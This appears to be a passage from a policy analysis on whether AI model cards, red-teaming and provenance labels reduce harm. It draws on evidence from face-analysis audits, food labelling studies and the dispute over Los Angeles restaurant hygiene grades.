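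Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification tools has barely begun. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are stopping such tools from spreading. One afternoon is too short to test a law, but research on an earlier US regulation is discouraging. Fontana and colleagues cite a study which found that the regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people made such pictures.

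### Why incident counts do not yield rates

These cases show that managers can overrule testers' doubts and that a company can leave its riskiest product out of a report. But people study such cases because something went wrong, so they don't show how often these practices work. OpenAI's testers, for example, may have stopped other bad updates that the public never heard about.

Incident databases collect many reported AI failures, largely from news coverage, but they don't yet allow a fair comparison between models with and without a given practice, mainly because they count incidents without measuring use. If a database lists 40 incidents for a model with a card and ten for a model without one, the first looks four times as harmful. But if the first has 400 million users and the second has 20 million, the second has five times as many incidents per user. If the second model's users are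 also ten times as active, it has half as many incidents per use as the first.

The counts are also unreliable. A database could record the Grok episode as one incident or as 1.8 million. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported an early count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive pictures in 24 hours, while the estimate by Conger and colleagues works out to about 200,000 a day. The two figures may cover different days and use different definitions, but an analyst who relied on the early one could be wrong by a factor of 30. Harms that never reach a journalist are missing from the counts, and a company that gets more press attention will tend to have more recorded incidents.

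Even accurate incident rates would not isolate the effect of a model card or red-team test. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If Grok caused more harm than a competitor that promptly published a detailed system card, the size of Grok's safety team could explain the difference better than the card.

The study by Fontana and colleagues comes closest to providing the data a comparison would need, because it divides confirmed cases by a known number of conversations. They could do this because Grok replies in public. Outsiders can't draw the same sample from chatbots whose conversations are private, so companies would have to give researchers their logs and dated records of which tests and safeguards were in place.

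## Disclosure and audit schemes with measured effects

Three makers of face-analysis software sharply cut their errors on darker-skinned women after researchers publicly named the companies in 2018. Food labels have led manufacturers to remove some ingredients and shoppers to change their choices slightly. The best-known evidence that disclosure reduces hospital admissions comes from restaurant grades in Los Angeles, but later research has cast doubt on it.

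### Face-analysis products before and after an audit

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They had the same access as any software developer, so they didn't need the companies' cooperation. Every product did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%, according to the MIT Media Lab study *Gender Shades*. The researchers sent their findings to the companies that December and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

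Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
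| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

The audit probably contributed to the improvement, since IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their new versions. But IBM told Quartz it had already been working on the problem for nine months, so it would have started before it received the results. That account fits IBM's faster release, which took 66 days compared with about 190 for the other two companies.

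The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because nobody had run the test on their products in 2017. They may have improved just as much from a worse start. Amazon's software did improve later. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports that it was wrong no more than 3.3% of the time for any of the four groups in the same benchmark. By then the second audit had named Amazon too, so publicity may also have caused this improvement, or the whole industry may have been getting better. On a different set of photographs, Amazon's software still misclassified 7.1% of African-American women.

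Companies also seem to have concentrated on what the auditors measured. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps in gender classification, but gaps of about 29 points in age classification. It also mentions transgender Uber drivers who were locked out of their accounts by faulty face analysis. None of these audits counted such harms. They are good evidence that publicity can improve a product, but they don't show how many people, if any, the improvement protected.

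### Food labels, shoppers and recipes

Food labels helped inspire model cards, and researchers have studied food labels for far longer. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries and separated the labels' effect on shoppers from their effect on product recipes.

| Who responded | What changed | Average change (95% confidence interval) | Studies or comparisons pooled |
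|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | Calories | −6.6% (−8.8% to −4.4%) | 31 |
| Shoppers | Total fat | −10.6% (−17.7% to −3.5%) | 13 |
| Shoppers | Vegetables | +13.5% (+2.4% to +24.6%) | 5 |
| Manufacturers | Artificial trans fat | −64.3% (−91.1% to −37.5%) | 3 |
| Manufacturers | Sodium | −8.9% (−17.3% to −0.6%) | 4 |

The labels had no significant effect on how much saturated fat, fruit or whole grain people ate, or on the sugar, saturated fat or calories in manufacturers' recipes, though few studies looked at those ingredients. In Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018), senior author Dariush Mozaffarian suggests that manufacturers can change additives such as trans fat and sodium more easily than natural ingredients.

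The effect on shoppers may be smaller than the table suggests, because many of its studies were not randomised. A 2025 Cochrane review, *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food*, pooled 16 randomised studies of calorie labels. People who saw a label chose 1.8% fewer calories, or about 11 fewer in a 600-calorie meal. They also ate an estimated 5.9% less, but the reviewers had little confidence in that figure.

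Since 2016, Chile has required a black warning label on packaged drinks with added sugar that exceed a set limit. *Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change* (Sehgal, Ng and colleagues, 2026) found that the sugar in the drinks households bought fell from 17.1 to 11.2 grams per person per day by mid-2019. New recipes for existing drinks accounted for 1.1 grams of the fall in the first two years, but only 0.3 grams after the limit tightened in 2018. Most of the later fall came from people continuing to switch drinks or buy less. Chile also restricted marketing to children and sales in schools, and the study had no comparison country, so the fall can't all be attributed to the labels.

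There is less evidence about outcomes closer to harm. Shangguan and colleagues found too few studies of obesity or metabolic risk to say whether food labels improve health. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies* gives figures for obesity and deaths in England, but they come from a model built on the assumption that labels immediately and permanently reduce the calories people buy.

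### The dispute over restaurant grades

Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County appeared to provide the missing evidence. In January 1998, after a television report showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, the county began giving restaurants letter grades to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%, and that restaurants earned about 5% more with an A than with a B. It also estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%.

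In the raw figures, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles in 1998 and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie also checked admissions for digestive illnesses that don't come from food, in case people in Los Angeles had become less likely to go to hospital. Those admissions rose by 2.9%.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted grades after the study came out. Fung, Graham and Weil used the Los Angeles grades as their leading example of successful disclosure.

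*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used hospital data going back to 1983 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. It found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before restaurant grading began. The main cause appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Cases then fell across the region as egg producers tightened their safety rules. Northern California never had the outbreak and so had no similar fall, which made Los Angeles look unusually successful by comparison.

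Orange County, next to Los Angeles, was a fairer comparison because it had the outbreak but didn't introduce grades.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

From 1997 to 1999, cases fell by 41% in Los Angeles and 46% in Orange County.

Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying Jin and Leslie's method to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. A sound method should have shown no effect there, but the estimated effect was about the same as in Los Angeles.

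Part of the trouble was the statistical model. To isolate the effect of grades, it needed to make this calculation:

effect = (food-borne change in LA − food-borne change elsewhere) − (other digestive change in LA − other digestive change elsewhere)

Jin and Leslie assumed that hospital admissions for food-borne illnesses and for other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but the trends diverged. When Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

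In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that hospital admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but accept that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. They suggest that the restaurant grades may also have made food safer in nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answer that the decline began in 1994 and that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles. The supposed benefit appeared across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998, even though inspectors needed months to grade the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants.

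Ho and colleagues have the better argument, but they showed only that the Los Angeles data can't establish an effect of grades on health, not that there is none. They did not dispute the findings on scores and revenue. But the higher scores are hard to interpret because an unusual number of restaurants suddenly scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking minor violations.

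Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI. Suppose reports of deepfake scams fall in California in 2027, after platforms there have to start showing provenance data. Before crediting the law, researchers would need to check whether reports had peaked before the rule took effect, and whether they also fell in places that had the same scammers but no such rule.

### Conditions for changing what producers do

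In the schemes that changed products or purchases, people could compare products on a simple measure that someone other than the producer could take or check. Buyers or competitors could act on the result, and producers knew how to improve. A handful of well-known schemes can't prove that all these conditions are necessary, but the conditions are a reasonable test for the three AI practices.

| Condition | Model cards | Red-teaming | C2PA |
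|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, comparable measure | Rarely | Rarely, because attacks and effort differ | Yes, but of origin, not truth or safety |
| Independent measurement | Seldom, because the developer writes the card | Sometimes, usually on terms the developer accepts | Yes, because outsiders can check signatures and test platforms |
| Audience able to act | Business customers and public buyers | The developer | Platforms, and viewers who see a label |
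| Producers able to improve | Yes, for many faults | Yes, for attacks that testers find | Yes, by attaching and displaying marks |

A single grade would work badly for AI models. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie warned that a report card for health insurers would mean different things to people who wanted low costs and people who wanted the best care. A grade for Brindle's model would have the same problem, since a travel company cares about photographs in dim light and a school cares about sexual images. A few standard error rates would be more useful than one letter. They would also be harder to inflate than the grades in San Diego, which Daniel Ho's research found were inflated, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

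IBM's results show why it matters who does the measuring. In its own version of the audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. Food companies also write their own labels, but anyone can buy the food and have it tested.

Information also works better when people see it while making a choice. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project that put San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others, and a prominent alert cut them by a further 9%. A label that the platform shows next to a picture is similarly well placed, unlike a warning deep inside a 300-page system card.

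Red-teaming could meet more of these conditions if outsiders organised it like the face-analysis audit. They would run the same attacks on several companies' public products, give the companies time to respond, publish the results with the companies' names, and repeat the test. The UK AI Security Institute's measure of expert hours is simple enough to use in such an audit, but the institute doesn't name the models in some of its most striking comparisons.

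Indicator's two audits of provenance labels already come close to this. Most of the platforms did better in the second audit, but that result has the same weakness as the face-analysis audit. Indicator left no comparable platforms out of the first test, so it had no control group.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI models change much faster than kitchens or recipes. Los Angeles inspected each restaurant about twice a year, and a grade could stay roughly accurate between inspections. The face-analysis audit came out nine months after its tests were run. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months after GPT-5.6, so an audit that slow could describe a model that many customers had already stopped using. Outside auditors would need to repeat their tests automatically, or assess both a company's models and how it develops them.

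It is hard to tell whether a scheme works when the harm it targets is rare. Jin and Leslie's data include only 309 to 431 hospital admissions a year for food-borne illness in Los Angeles County. In a working paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found that a few outbreaks caused most such admissions, and that better statistical methods could miss even a substantial effect.

Outbreaks make it harder to distinguish a real fall in cases from chance. Suppose a city has about 400 cases a year. If each case is independent, the total typically varies by about 20 (the square root of 400) by chance, so a fall of 80 would stand out. If the cases instead come in about ten outbreaks of 40 people, the number of outbreaks typically varies by about three, or 120 cases, so a fall of 80 would be easy to miss.

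Some AI harms also come in outbreaks, so a year with an episode like the one involving Grok would have a high count whatever the law required. For a catastrophe that has never happened, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with a chatbot, there is no count to compare.

The biggest difference is who bears the harm. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a C grade protects her own health, and the restaurant loses money. The woman in an altered photograph isn't Brindle's customer, so she can't take her business elsewhere. The customer is the man who wants the picture, and a bad safety score would attract him. Publishing results could still shame Brindle into fixing its filter, but it would then lose customers who wanted the filter to fail.
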